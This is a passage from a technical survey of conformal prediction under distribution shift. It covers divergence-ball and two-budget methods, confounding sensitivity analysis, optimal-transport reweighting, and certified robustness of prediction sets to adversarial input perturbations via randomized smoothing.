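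This comparison somewhat understates how well a single ball can do, because coverage depends only on the scores, which have shifted much less than the inputs. The scores' divergence is about 0.15, and a single ball with that budget would give intervals of ±3.4 days, only 10% wider than the separated ones. But to find this smaller budget before any labels arrive, the user would need the likelihood ratio to work out how the new inputs change the scores, and a user who has the ratio can reweight directly.

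The example also shows how conservative the bound for estimated ratios can be. If the classifier's estimates implied 40% children instead of 50%, the total variation distance would be 0.1. The slope of g is 1.25, so the guarantee would drop from 90% to 77.5%. The intervals would shrink to ±2.9 days but still cover about 90% of stays.

### Ai and Ren's experiments

Ai and Ren compared their method with ordinary, reweighted and single-ball conformal prediction. In every test they set the single ball's budget to ρ plus the estimated divergence of the inputs, so it had the disadvantage just described. They did not test Cauchois and colleagues' procedures for choosing a budget from the variation in the scores.

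The simulation had 50 input variables, 2,000 labelled examples, 2,000 test examples and a 90% coverage target. It shifted the means of two inputs by 0.1, 0.5 or 0.8 standard deviations and made large errors 1.59 times as common, a conditional divergence of 0.01. Ordinary and reweighted sets covered less than 90%. The separated method had almost exactly 90% coverage when its budget was 0.01 and stayed reasonably close to the target for budgets up to 0.025. The single ball covered far more than 90% and often produced infinite intervals, because its budget under the largest input shift was about 0.65, which requires about 17,000 calibration examples, and there were 1,000.

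Two features of this simulation favour the separated method. The errors had the same spread at every input, so the input shift had little effect on coverage and the single ball's extra budget was almost entirely unnecessary. The change in the errors was also the worst possible for a budget of 0.01 and a 90% target, which is why coverage was so close to 90%. If a change of the same size had reduced coverage less, the separated sets would also have been too wide.

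The other tests used real data, with an 80% target and 100 random splits each:

- The first used records of 10,391 students, 3,384 of whom had received a lesson on "growth mindset", the belief that ability can develop. The task was to predict how the others would have done with the lesson. Nobody can observe this, so Ai and Ren simulated the outcomes and hid two relevant variables from the methods.
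- The second predicted whether people in South Dakota earned more than $50,000 a year, using census data from New York.
- The third predicted how willing people were to share headlines about COVID-19, with an original study as the labelled data and a later replication as the test.

The methods ranked the same way in all three tests. Ordinary and reweighted sets covered less than 80%, although reweighting helped in the census and headline tests. The single ball covered much more than 80%, but its sets were much larger, and some were infinite in the headline test. The separated method's coverage was close to 80% over a wide range of budgets. These results are encouraging because the experimenters did not design the shifts in the census and headline data. But the paper reports results for a range of budgets rather than for one chosen in advance, so a user still has to find a suitable value.

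To choose the budget, Ai and Ren suggest estimating an upper limit on ρ from a few labelled test examples. Without labels, they suggest computing the sets for several budgets and weighing robustness against set size. As with a single ball, a budget that is too small weakens the guarantee but does not remove it. For example, with a budget of 0.01, a true divergence of 0.02 and a known ratio, coverage is still at least 88%.

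### Hidden confounding as a shift budget

In studies of medical or social treatments, the budget can have a more concrete meaning. Each person has two possible outcomes, one with the treatment and one without, and researchers see only one. To predict how an untreated person would have fared with the treatment, they must calibrate on people who received it. The two groups may differ in recorded ways, such as age, which reweighting can correct, but also in unrecorded ways. If doctors gave a drug only to critically ill patients and didn't record how ill they were, the drug would look worse than it is. Statisticians call such an unrecorded influence on both treatment and outcome a hidden confounder.

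*Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects* (Jin, Ren and Candès, 2021) limits the strength of hidden confounding with a number Γ ≥ 1. Among people with the same recorded features, knowing the hidden factor may multiply or divide the odds of treatment by at most Γ. With Γ = 1 there is no hidden confounding. With Γ = 2, someone whose recorded features imply a 50% chance of treatment could have had a true chance anywhere between 33% and 67%. A doctor can judge whether that is plausible much more easily than whether a divergence of 0.01 is. An older model by Paul Rosenbaum instead compares the odds of treatment for two people with the same recorded features. Any confounding within Rosenbaum's limit is also within Jin and colleagues' limit for the same Γ. *Comparison of Methods for Sensitivity Analysis of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* applies Rosenbaum's model to data on Alzheimer's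 disease.

Let e(x) be the chance of treatment given the recorded features x. For predictions about untreated people, the likelihood ratio is proportional to (1 − e(x))/e(x), multiplied by an unknown factor between 1/Γ and Γ. This gives each calibration example a lowest possible weight ℓᵢ and a highest possible weight uᵢ. The worst case puts the lowest weights on small scores and the highest on large ones. The threshold is therefore the k-th smallest score for the smallest k that satisfies

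(sum of ℓᵢ over the k smallest scores) / (the same sum + sum of uᵢ over the other scores + u for the new input) ≥ 1 − α.

If everyone had the same chance of treatment, Γ = 2 would raise the level for a 90% target to 97.3% in large samples. A second procedure in the paper needs only about 95% because it also uses the fact that a likelihood ratio must average to one. It guarantees coverage for the particular calibration set with a chosen high probability, but requires a safety margin for sampling error. *Conformal Sensitivity Analysis for Individual Treatment Effects* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2021) presents an independently developed method equivalent to the first procedure.

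Jin and colleagues also calculate how large the budget Γ must be before each person's prediction interval for the treatment's effect includes zero. They call this the person's Γ-value. In data on students and a mindset intervention, with 90% intervals, 20% of students had Γ-values above 1.05 and 7.2% had values above 2. Roughly speaking, to explain away the apparent benefit for the 7.2%, a hidden factor would have to more than double the odds of receiving the intervention or cut them by more than half.

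The guarantee is that, if the true Γ is at most 2, a randomly chosen student has at most a 10% chance of both not benefiting and having a Γ-value above 2. Only 7.2% of students had such values, so the guarantee alone doesn't rule out that all of them are false positives. If the true Γ is at most 1.05, at least about half of the 20% should have benefited. Jin and colleagues leave claims about whole groups of selected people to a companion paper.

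Γ limits the likelihood ratio at every point, whereas a divergence limits its average. If a hidden factor almost determines treatment for a few people, Γ must be very large, but the divergence may remain small. Ai and Ren adapt their method to this case, with weights proportional to 1/e(x) for predictions about the whole population.

### Allowing for errors in the weights

Taking the worst case over Γ also protects against some error in the estimated chance of treatment, because such an error reduces the guaranteed coverage only if it pushes ℓᵢ above the true ratio or uᵢ below it. *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (Jonkers and Ziegel, 2026) builds in this protection deliberately by putting a lower and an upper limit around each estimated weight. It calls the resulting set of possible weights a weight-uncertainty box.

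For each number y, the method gives a lower and an upper limit on the probability that the answer is at most y. These limits form a band of possible forecasts. If the box contains all the true weights with a chosen probability, then the band contains a calibrated forecast with at least that probability. A forecast is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often events occur. The user can also read prediction intervals off the band.

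Jonkers and Ziegel tested three ways of building the bands on simulated data with five input variables and a pure covariate shift. The table shows the coverage of 90% intervals.

| Weights | Based on residuals | Based on bins | Based on isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 87.8% | 86.0% |
| True | 90.7% | 93.4% | 93.9% |
| Estimated | 91.3% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Estimated, with a box | 95.3% | 96.3% | 97.1% |

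Estimated weights did as well as the true ones here, so coverage was already sufficient and the boxes only increased it. The argument for using boxes depends on harder problems, with more variables or less data, which this simulation does not include. In a second test, on the design of virus shells for gene therapy, weighting restored coverage to about 90% or more. The designers had chosen the distribution of new sequences, so they could calculate the weights and did not need a box.

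The boxes protect against a different error than Ai and Ren's budget does. The computable version of the boxes assumes that only the inputs have shifted, and it gives no protection if the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed. It also needs limits that hold for all the weights simultaneously. In the experiments, these limits came from a fitted model and are valid only asymptotically.

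### Using a few labels from the new source

A user who can label a few hundred examples from the new source doesn't need a budget or a likelihood ratio, because ordinary conformal prediction calibrated on those examples has the right marginal coverage. Its coverage can still be far too low on particular inputs. In the hospital example, even the separated intervals cover 99.5% of adults' stays but only 84% of children's.

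In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) address this by keeping the old classifier and using some of the new labels to train a second, simpler "audit" model, which predicts whether the old one's top answer is correct. If there are two possible labels and the audit model estimates a 70% chance that the top answer is correct, that answer gets a probability of 0.7 and the other gets 0.3. The method computes scores from these revised probabilities and calibrates them on the remaining new labels. Another version keeps the old scores but sets thresholds that guarantee 90% coverage in groups defined by the audit model's estimates, such as inputs with an estimate of at most 70%.

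In one test, the old classifier had been trained to detect tumours in tissue images from one hospital, and 10% of the new images came from another hospital. With 200 to 2,000 new labels, every method reached 90% coverage overall. Ordinary conformal sets covered too few of the images on which the classifier was unreliable. The audited sets covered more of those images and were about the same size on average. Retraining the classifier on the new labels gave overly large sets that barely distinguished easy images from hard ones.

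The "unknown shift" in the paper's title is between the old training data and the new source. The new labels must come from the same distribution as the later test examples, so the guarantee does not cover any further shift. The user also has to divide these labels between calibration and training the audit model. If 200 labels are split evenly, coverage varies by about three percentage points from one sample to another, and the audit model has only 100 examples to learn from. Zhou and colleagues name the method's dependence on a good audit model as its main limitation.

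## Combining small perturbations with rare large changes

The methods so far mostly describe a shift by how much more or less common examples become. This fails when the test data contain values that never occurred in the calibration data. Suppose a model forecasts the temperature at a weather station whose thermometer reports whole degrees, and the station replaces it with one that reads 0.3 degrees higher. Readings of 20 and 21 become 20.3 and 21.3, which had zero probability before, so the chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler divergences between the old and new data are infinite. No ball of either kind contains the new data, although the forecasts are at most 0.3 degrees worse. The total variation distance is 1, the largest possible, because every reading has moved. The scores may have shifted much less, but a user who knows only about the thermometer can't calculate the divergence between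 the old and new scores.

*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) proposes an ambiguity set with two budgets, one for small changes to every example and one for arbitrary changes to a few.

### Two budgets

The set contains every test distribution that we can build from the calibration distribution in two steps.

1. Move every example by a distance of at most ε.
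2. Take a fraction of at most ρ of the examples and move them anywhere.

To write this in symbols, let P be the calibration distribution and Q the test distribution. A coupling γ is a joint distribution of pairs (z₁, z₂) in which z₁ follows P and z₂ follows Q. It amounts to a plan for moving the probability in P so that it forms Q. The Lévy–Prokhorov discrepancy is the share of probability that even the best plan must move farther than ε:

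LP_ε(P, Q) = min over γ of γ(‖z₁ − z₂‖ > ε).

The ambiguity set consists of every Q with LP_ε(P, Q) ≤ ρ. Both the small perturbations and the rare large changes may depend on the example, so the worst-case shift can change exactly those examples that the prediction sets barely cover.

When ρ = 0, no example moves farther than ε, and the set is a ball in the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which is the longest move under the best transport plan. When ε = 0, the set is a total variation ball, because the total variation distance is the smallest share of probability that has to move. For the new thermometer, ε must be 0.3 and ρ can be 0. If it also garbles 2% of its readings, ρ must be 0.02.

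### How the budgets carry over to scores

As with divergence balls, we want to replace the shift of the examples with a shift of their scores. This now requires the score to be Lipschitz, meaning that there is a number L such that moving an example by any distance changes its score by at most L times that distance.

Suppose a plan moves at most a fraction ρ of the examples farther than ε. The other examples move by at most ε, so their scores change by at most Lε. The score distribution therefore lies in a set of the same kind, with budgets Lε and ρ.

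Unlike with divergence balls, some score distributions in this ball may not arise from any permitted shift of the data, because L is the steepest slope of the score anywhere and the score may be much flatter around most examples. The worst case over the ball can therefore be worse than anything a permitted shift could produce.

In the thermometer example, only the answer y moves and the score is |y − f(x)|, so L = 1. If the inputs move too, L depends on the model's steepest slope, which for a neural network may be very large and hard to compute. A continuous score can fail the condition even when the data lie in a closed and bounded region, although Aolaritei and colleagues state otherwise. For example, the square root is continuous between 0 and 1, but its slope grows without limit near zero.

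### The two-budget quantile

From here on, ε is in the units of the score. Fix a threshold q, and let F(t) be the share of calibration scores at or below t. A score at or below q − ε stays at or below q if it moves by at most ε, so only the fraction ρ that may move farther can cross the threshold. Hence

coverage ≥ F(q − ε) − ρ.

Shifts in the set can come arbitrarily close to this bound by raising every score by ε and then moving a fraction ρ of the scores from just below the threshold to just above it.

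For coverage of at least 1 − α, F(q − ε) must be at least 1 − α + ρ. This gives the worst-case quantile:

q = (the 1 − α + ρ quantile of the calibration scores) + ε.

So ρ raises the quantile level, and ε adds a fixed amount to the threshold. As with total variation, ρ must be smaller than α.

With n calibration scores, the user takes the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α + ρ) rounded up, and adds ε. If the test example is independent of the calibration data, the rank argument gives coverage of at least 1 − α on average over calibration samples. The correction that Aolaritei and colleagues published uses a rank one higher than necessary. For a 90% target, raising ρ from 0 to 0.02 increases the smallest usable calibration set from 9 examples to 12. With 999 scores, it increases k from 900 to 920. Raising ε requires no extra data because it does not change k.

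### The thermometer in numbers

Suppose the forecast errors are normal with a standard deviation of one degree, and the calibration set is large. The table shows the interval's half-width in degrees for different targets and budgets.

| Target coverage | No budget | ε = 0.3 only | ρ = 0.02 only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.64 | 1.94 | 1.75 | 2.05 |
| 95% | 1.96 | 2.26 | 2.17 | 2.47 |
| 97% | 2.17 | 2.47 | 2.58 | 2.88 |

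The local budget adds 0.3 degrees in every row. The global budget adds 0.11 degrees at a 90% target and 0.41 at a 97% target. Scores are sparser in the tail, so the same step in level spans a wider range of scores there.

The worst-case coverage of the ordinary 90% interval is F(1.64 − 0.3) − 0.02, or 80%. For coverage to fall this far, the thermometer's error would have to move every reading further from its forecast, raising those above the forecast and lowering those below it. A thermometer that reads 0.3 degrees too high everywhere moves about half of the readings closer to their forecasts, and coverage falls only to 88.5%. The robust interval of ±2.05 degrees covers 96% of readings if nothing has changed, and 93% if all readings are 0.3 degrees too high and another 2% are wildly wrong. The two budgets describe the size of the change well but don't specify its direction, so the interval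 is wider than necessary because it guards against the worst direction for every reading.

### Tests on digits, photographs and camera traps

Aolaritei and colleagues first tested the method on ImageNet and MNIST (handwritten digits), using shifts that match the method's assumptions. They calibrated on clean images, then added random noise of up to u to every pixel of the test images and replaced a fraction p of the test labels with a neighbouring label. The three settings for (p, u) ranged from (0.01, 0.25) to (0.05, 1.0). The target was 90% coverage, and the score was the negative logarithm of the classifier's probability for the label.

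They set ρ = p. The theory also suggests setting ε = Lu, but estimating L gave a bound too loose to be useful. They instead used L = 2 throughout, without a proof, because it was enough in practice. For comparison, they ran ordinary conformal prediction and Cauchois and colleagues' chi-squared method, whose budget they tuned by hand for each setting.

Across 30 random splits, ordinary sets lost more coverage as the noise and the share of wrong labels grew. Both robust methods kept 90% coverage in all settings. Their sets were similar in size on ImageNet, but the two-budget sets were significantly smaller on MNIST. The paper shows these results only as plots.

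Both methods use the same scores and output every label below a threshold, so they give identical sets whenever their budgets lead to the same threshold. The chi-squared sets on MNIST were larger because their threshold was higher than it needed to be. Aolaritei and colleagues found the chi-squared budget hard to tune precisely because coverage was so sensitive to it. The practical advantage of having two budgets is that a user who knows roughly how noisy the images are and how many labels are wrong can use this knowledge to set ε and ρ.

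The third test used iWildCam, a collection of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, each with one of 182 possible labels. Calibration images came from the cameras that had supplied the training data, and test images came from cameras in other places, with different backgrounds, lighting and animals. The size of such a shift can't be known in advance, so the experimenters tried every combination of ε up to 2 and ρ up to 0.02. Ordinary conformal sets contained the correct label for less than 90% of test images. The robust sets held about 7 labels at the combinations that gave exactly 90% coverage.

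The paper concludes that the two budgets can capture real shifts. The evidence is weak, because some threshold always gives 90% coverage, and a large enough ε alone or ρ alone would reach that threshold. Finding the line also required the test labels. The paper leaves automatic estimation of the budgets to future work.

### A guarantee for the calibration sample at hand

The coverage guarantee for the two-budget quantile again holds only on average over calibration samples. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (August 2026) derives a stronger, calibration-conditional guarantee. With probability at least 1 − η over the draw of the calibration sample, the resulting threshold has coverage of at least 1 − α.

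The difference is large in practice. In a test with no shift, where each calibration sample contained 1,000 clean ImageNet images, ordinary 90% prediction sets had an average coverage of 90.1%, but only 55% of the calibration samples gave coverage of 90% or more.

One remedy is to raise the level of the quantile by √(ln(1/η)/(2n)). This margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far the share of calibration scores below the true quantile is likely to differ from its expected value. With n = 1,000 and η = 0.1, the margin is 3.4 percentage points, so a 90% target requires the 93.4% quantile. In the same test, this margin gave at least 90% coverage for every calibration sample, but the average set grew from 1.8 to 2.7 labels. A smaller margin, calculated exactly from the binomial distribution, gave sets averaging 2.0 labels and at least 90% coverage for 90.4% of the samples,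 close to the intended 90%.

The other remedy comes from distributionally robust optimization, which chooses the decision that performs best under the worst distribution in an ambiguity set. Here the decision is the threshold, and the set is an ∞-Wasserstein ball around the observed calibration scores. The solution adds the ball's radius to the ordinary quantile, just as the two-budget quantile adds ε. A radius of (1/m)√(ln(2/η)/(2n)) is large enough if the scores' density is at least m throughout their range. Since m is usually unknown, users tend to tune the radius instead, and the guarantee for the true distribution no longer follows.

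Both remedies raise the threshold. If the scores have density d at the threshold, raising the level by a small amount c raises the threshold by about c/d. Raising the level or adding directly to the threshold can account for either sampling error or distribution shift, and the paper combines the two methods. Its conformal version takes the quantile at level 1 − α + ρ + √(ln(1/η)/(2n)) and adds ε. With 1,000 examples, ρ = 0.02 and η = 0.1, a 90% target requires the 95.4% quantile plus ε.

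### Five thresholds on corrupted images

The paper compares five robust thresholds on ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet pictures with artificial corruptions at five levels of severity. Each of the 200 runs calibrated the thresholds on 1,000 clean images and tested them on the other 49,000 after adding Gaussian noise, motion blur or fog. The score was one minus the predicted probability of the label. The two-budget methods used ε = 0.002 and ρ = 0.02, chosen so that Aolaritei and colleagues' threshold would reach 90% coverage at the lowest severity. The methods with only a Wasserstein budget used ε = 0.008.

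The table gives the results for the mildest motion blur. "Reliability" is the share of calibration samples that gave at least the target coverage of 90%. The last column shows how often the threshold rose so high that the prediction set contained all 1,000 labels.

| Threshold | Average coverage | Reliability | Median set size | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal | 87.4% | 1.5% | 1.8 | 0% |
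| Wasserstein budget, conformal margin | 94.8% | 100% | 4.4 | 3% |
| Wasserstein budget, added radius | 91.8% | 73% | 2.7 | 3.5% |
| Two budgets, average guarantee | 90.7% | 74.5% | 2.5 | 0% |
| Two budgets, conformal margin | 96.0% | 100% | 6.8 | 0% |
| Two budgets, added radius | 96.7% | 98% | 10.7 | 34% |

Because the methods differ only in their thresholds, those with higher coverage produce larger prediction sets. Aolaritei and colleagues' method achieves the 90% average coverage it guarantees. The stronger guarantee requires prediction sets with more than twice as many labels.

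The last column reflects a problem with adding a fixed amount to a score that cannot exceed 1. A threshold of 0.99 admits every label with a probability of at least 1%. Adding 0.002 lowers this cut-off to 0.8%, adding 0.008 lowers it to 0.2%, and adding 0.02, the radius the experimenters used, removes it. They found that, for such scores, raising ρ enlarges the sets much more gradually than raising ε.

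As the corruption grew, every fixed budget became too small. Under Gaussian noise, the coverage of ordinary sets fell from 87% at the lowest severity to 50% at the highest. The two-budget threshold with the conformal margin met its guarantee for all three corruptions at the two lowest severities, then failed increasingly often. The version with an added radius failed last. At the highest severity, it still reached 90% coverage for about 40% of calibration samples, but it did so by including every label.

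Scores without an upper limit give better results. In a test on recorded traffic, a simple model predicted a vehicle's position six seconds ahead from its current speed and direction, and the prediction set was a circle around that point. Calibrating in Boston and testing in Singapore made almost no difference, because 90% of the errors were below about 24 metres in both cities. Calibrating on vehicles that drove straight and testing on vehicles that turned reduced coverage to 67%, with a radius of 20 metres. With ε = 5 metres and ρ = 0.05, Aolaritei and colleagues' threshold raised coverage to 90.5% with a radius of 30 metres, about the smallest radius that could have reached 90%. The conformal margin raised coverage to 97% with a radius of 37 metres.

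All five thresholds require the budget as an input. The paper lists estimating the budget from data, while allowing for estimation error, as an open problem.

### Estimating the lost coverage

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) uses unlabelled test inputs, rather than an assumed budget, to bound the coverage lost under a shift. It then reweights the calibration scores to reduce this bound.

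They start from the total coverage gap, which is the absolute difference between coverage with and without the shift, averaged over all miscoverage levels α from 0 to 1. Let F be the share of calibration scores at or below a given value, and G the same share for test scores. With a large calibration set, the gap at a threshold q is |F(q) − G(q)|. If α is uniform between 0 and 1, the threshold has the same distribution as a calibration score, so

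total gap ≤ ∫ p(s) |F(s) − G(s)| ds,

where p is the density of the calibration scores. The right side is at most the peak of p multiplied by the area between the curves F and G. This area is the 1-Wasserstein distance, the average distance that the best plan moves the scores.

Computing G requires test labels. Without them, a classifier still gives a score to every possible label, and the true label's score must lie between the lowest and the highest of these. Taking the lowest score for every test image gives a curve G_low that lies on or above G, and taking the highest gives a curve G_high on or below it. By the triangle inequality, |F − G| is at most |F − G_high| + (G − G_high), and also at most |F − G_low| + (G_low − G). The average of these two limits no longer contains the unknown G:

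|F − G| ≤ ½ (|F − G_high| + |F − G_low| + G_low − G_high).

When there are many labels, the two curves are far apart and the bound is loose. A second version therefore draws one label per image for each curve, using the classifier's probabilities for the first and choosing completely at random for the second. The first curve describes a classifier whose probabilities are exactly right, and the second describes a classifier whose probabilities carry no information about the label. The true curve usually lay between them in the experiments, but nothing guarantees this.

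The method then weights each calibration score and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to reduce the bound. The table shows average coverage for a 90% target, with the average number of labels per set in brackets. Each run used 300 labelled calibration images and 300 unlabelled test images. The ImageNet-C columns average over 15 kinds of corruption.

| Method | iWildCam | ImageNet-C, severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
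|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 79.6% (24) | 78.7% (3) | 58.7% (3) | 29.8% (3) |
| Estimated likelihood ratios | 80.3% (26) | 84.0% (5) | 71.7% (13) | 48.2% (29) |
| Transport, lowest and highest scores | 85.2% (38) | 92.7% (18) | 89.4% (72) | 74.7% (151) |
| Transport, model's and random labels | 88.2% (46) | 94.8% (29) | 93.5% (123) | 84.0% (266) |
| Best achievable | 90.0% (52) | 89.8% (11) | 89.9% (80) | 89.7% (339) |

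The transport weights recovered most of the lost coverage without test labels or a budget, and did far better than estimated likelihood ratios. They worked about equally well when the experimenters also changed how common each label was. A competing method, which scales the threshold by the classifier's uncertainty on the test images, covered 93.7% at severity 3 without this change but only 59.7% with it.

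The last row shows what a user could achieve with labelled test images. Even then, 90% coverage at severity 5 requires 339 of the 1,000 labels, so these sets are large mostly because the classifier fails on badly corrupted images, not because calibration is pessimistic. On iWildCam, the best achievable sets held 52 labels, compared with about 7 in Aolaritei and colleagues' test. Both scores rank the labels in the same order, so the difference must come from the classifiers or the choice of images.

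The theory doesn't fully explain how good these results are. Once the reweighted curve lies between G_low and G_high, the right side of the last inequality equals the distance between those two curves, wherever the true curve is. Reducing the bound further therefore may not bring the weighted scores closer to the test scores. The bound also applies to an average over all values of α, so it doesn't guarantee coverage at the level the user chose. Correia and Louizos warn that the weights can make coverage worse when the data have hardly shifted, and advise users to check for a shift first.

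## Guarding against deliberate changes to an input

An attacker can work out which small change to an image does the most harm, whereas fog and sensor noise degrade the image in ways that don't depend on the classifier. Suppose the user calibrates on clean images, and the attacker may then replace each test input x with any x̃ within an ℓ2 distance δ of it. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The attacker tries to keep the true answer out of the prediction set. A robust method must keep coverage at 1 − α whichever change the attacker picks.

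Tiny changes to an input can make ordinary prediction sets miss the true label far more often than intended. In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) limited the changes to a distance of δ = 0.125 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and δ = 0.25 for ImageNet. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.125 spread evenly over a CIFAR image changes each value by about 0.002, a little over half of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. Under attack, the coverage of ordinary 90% sets fell to 27% on CIFAR-10, 29% on CIFAR-100 and 38% on ImageNet.

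### Why a bound on the score is enough

Suppose we know that no permitted change can raise the score of any answer by more than M:

s(x̃, y) ≤ s(x, y) + M.

The user computes the threshold q from clean calibration data as usual, but outputs every answer y with s(x̃, y) ≤ q + M. Any answer that scores at most q on the clean input x scores at most q + M on the altered input x̃, so the robust set for x̃ contains every answer in the ordinary set for x. The user sees only x̃ and can't compute the ordinary set, but by the rank argument that set has coverage of at least 1 − α, so the robust set does too. The attacker may know the model, the calibration data and the threshold, and may use any algorithm to find the change.

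This is the previous section's two-budget quantile with ε = M and ρ = 0. Gendler and colleagues construct a score with a proven limit on how steeply it can rise, which Aolaritei and colleagues did not have for their score.

### Averaging the score over noise

Their four-step construction relies on randomized smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues developed for ordinary classifiers in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

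1. Choose a score between 0 and 1, such as one minus the probability that the model gives to a label.
2. Make many copies of the input, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and average the score over the copies. Call the average A(x, y).
3. Transform the average into Φ⁻¹(A(x, y)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.
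4. Calibrate on the transformed scores and raise the threshold by δ/σ.

To see where δ/σ comes from, think of the noisy copies as a cloud of points around the input. Changing the input by δ moves the centre of the cloud by δ. Among all scores between 0 and 1 with an average of p over the old cloud, which one rises the most? It must equal 1 at the points that the move makes relatively more likely, and 0 elsewhere. For Gaussian noise, these points lie on one side of a plane at right angles to the move. The average is then simply the share of a normal distribution on one side of a cut, and it rises from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + δ/σ). The actual score can't rise by more than this worst one, so

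A(x̃, y) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(A(x, y)) + δ/σ).

Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides gives the bound we need, with M = δ/σ. The argument works for any architecture because it uses no properties of the network. *COLEP* (2024) uses the same formula to limit how far an attack can raise or lower each class probability.

For example, if the threshold for the averaged score is 0.90, the set contains every label with an average probability of at least 10%. With δ/σ = 0.5, the transformed threshold rises from 1.28 to 1.78, which corresponds to an averaged score of about 0.963, so the robust set contains every label with an average probability of at least 3.7%. With δ/σ = 1, the minimum probability falls to 1.1%.

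A larger σ reduces δ/σ but makes the images harder to recognise. On CIFAR-100, the sets shrank as δ/σ increased from 1/8 to 1/2 and grew again beyond that, so Gendler and colleagues recommend σ = 2δ. With δ = 0.125 and σ = 0.25, the noise in a CIFAR image has a length of about 14, more than 100 times that of the attacker's change. The classifier must cope with this noise, and the sets were often large unless Gendler and colleagues trained it on noisy images.

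### Coverage under attack

In the experiments, smoothing without raising the threshold increased coverage under attack to 86.8% on CIFAR-10, 87.1% on CIFAR-100 and 88.1% on ImageNet. Also raising the threshold by δ/σ brought coverage slightly above 90% on all three. These figures are averages over 50 random splits of the data into calibration and test images.

Part of the improvement may come from training, because the ordinary sets used a classifier trained on clean images and the smoothed sets used one trained on noisy images. Gendler and colleagues also used a stronger attack against the smoothed classifiers. Other attacks might reduce coverage further, so they calculated a guaranteed minimum for the unraised threshold, roughly the share of calibration scores at or below q − M. This minimum was close to the coverage they measured, so the bound was not very pessimistic here.

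An attacker looks for the worst case, so its rarity is also a weaker objection here. The bound is still pessimistic about the score. It allows for a score that jumps from 0 to 1 at the worst possible plane, and a real network may behave much better.

### The missing sampling error

Nobody can compute the average over all possible noise exactly. Gendler and colleagues estimated it from 256 noisy copies of each CIFAR image and 64 of each ImageNet image, and left a bound on the estimation error to future work. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), two of whom had worked on the original method, showed in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* that using estimates invalidates the guarantee in practice, because the inequality holds only for exact averages.

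Bounding the error of every calibration score doesn't work well, because the threshold depends on all the scores. With 10,000 calibration images and a 99.9% confidence bound for each, the probability that all the bounds hold is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%.

Yan and colleagues avoid this by treating the estimate itself as the score. The estimates for clean images are exchangeable, so the ordinary threshold q for these estimates is valid without any correction. Only the test image needs one. The proof goes from the estimate for the clean image to its exact average, then to the exact average for the altered image, and finally to the estimate for the altered image. The middle step is the smoothing bound. By Hoeffding's inequality, each of the other two adds an error of at most

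b = √(ln(1/β)/(2N)),

except with probability β, where N is the number of noisy copies. The repaired set contains every label y that satisfies

Â(x̃, y) − b ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(q + b) + δ/σ),

where Â is the estimated average and q comes from the slightly higher level 1 − α + 2β.

This correction can make the prediction sets much larger. Yan and colleagues used N = 256 and β = 0.001, which gives b = 0.116. If q is 0.90, then q + b exceeds 1 and the set must contain every label. With δ/σ = 0.5, the set must contain every label once q is above about 0.64. In their tests, the repaired method returned all 10 labels on CIFAR-10, all 100 on CIFAR-100 and all 1,000 on ImageNet.

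To get useful sets, they changed the score before smoothing it. They replaced each score with its rank among 500 extra held-out examples, then passed the rank through a steep S-shaped curve centred on the 90th percentile. This pushes most scores close to 0 or 1, so few lie just above the threshold and raising it adds fewer labels. The average set on CIFAR-10 then had 2.3 labels. On CIFAR-100 it had 26, or 18 when they also trained the network to produce small robust sets. ImageNet also needed a tighter error bound, which reduced the average to 59 labels.

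Using more noisy copies also makes the prediction sets smaller, but slowly. On CIFAR-10, going from 256 to 4,096 copies took 16 times as much computation and reduced the average set from 2.29 to 1.82 labels.

### Using the whole distribution of scores

The smoothing bound uses only the average score over the noisy copies. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) tightens the bound by also using how those scores are distributed.

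Suppose a label's score is 0.4 on half of the noisy copies and 0.6 on the other half, so the average is 0.5, and that δ/σ = 0.5. If we knew only the average, the score could be 0 on half of the copies and 1 on the rest, and an attack might raise the average to Φ(0.5), or 0.69. Knowing the distribution of scores gives a tighter bound. The score never exceeds 0.6, and an attack can raise the share of copies with that score from 50% to at most 69%, so it can raise the average to at most 0.31 × 0.4 + 0.69 × 0.6 = 0.54. The method divides the range of scores into many bins and applies the smoothing bound to the probability that the score falls below each bin's edge.

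Zargarbashi and colleagues' sets were smaller than Gendler and colleagues' at every radius and on every data set in the paper, with the largest gains on ImageNet and on Cora-ML, a network of research papers linked by citations. Most of these comparisons left out the sampling error. When Zargarbashi and colleagues included it, using 10,000 noisy copies per image, their sets stayed small on CIFAR-10, while Gendler and colleagues' method returned almost all ten labels at large radii. They also argue that converting the radius into a divergence-ball budget would make the sets needlessly large, because the ball would contain many shifts that no permitted change to the input can produce.

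Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the work at test time. The methods so far compute, for every label of every test image, the lowest score it could have had before the attack. Their method instead computes the highest score that an attack could give to the true label of each calibration image, and sets the threshold from these worst-case scores. The worst-case score of the test image's true label is exchangeable with them, and its actual score after the attack can't be higher, so coverage is again at least 1 − α. For 204 calibration and 100 test images from CIFAR-10, this reduced the running time from 3.1 to 0.9 seconds. These times are too short to include running the network on all the noisy copies. The saving grows with the number of test images and labels.

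### Poisoned calibration data

An attacker might also tamper with the calibration data to make the threshold too low. Tampering with the training data is less dangerous for coverage, because the rank argument holds for any model.

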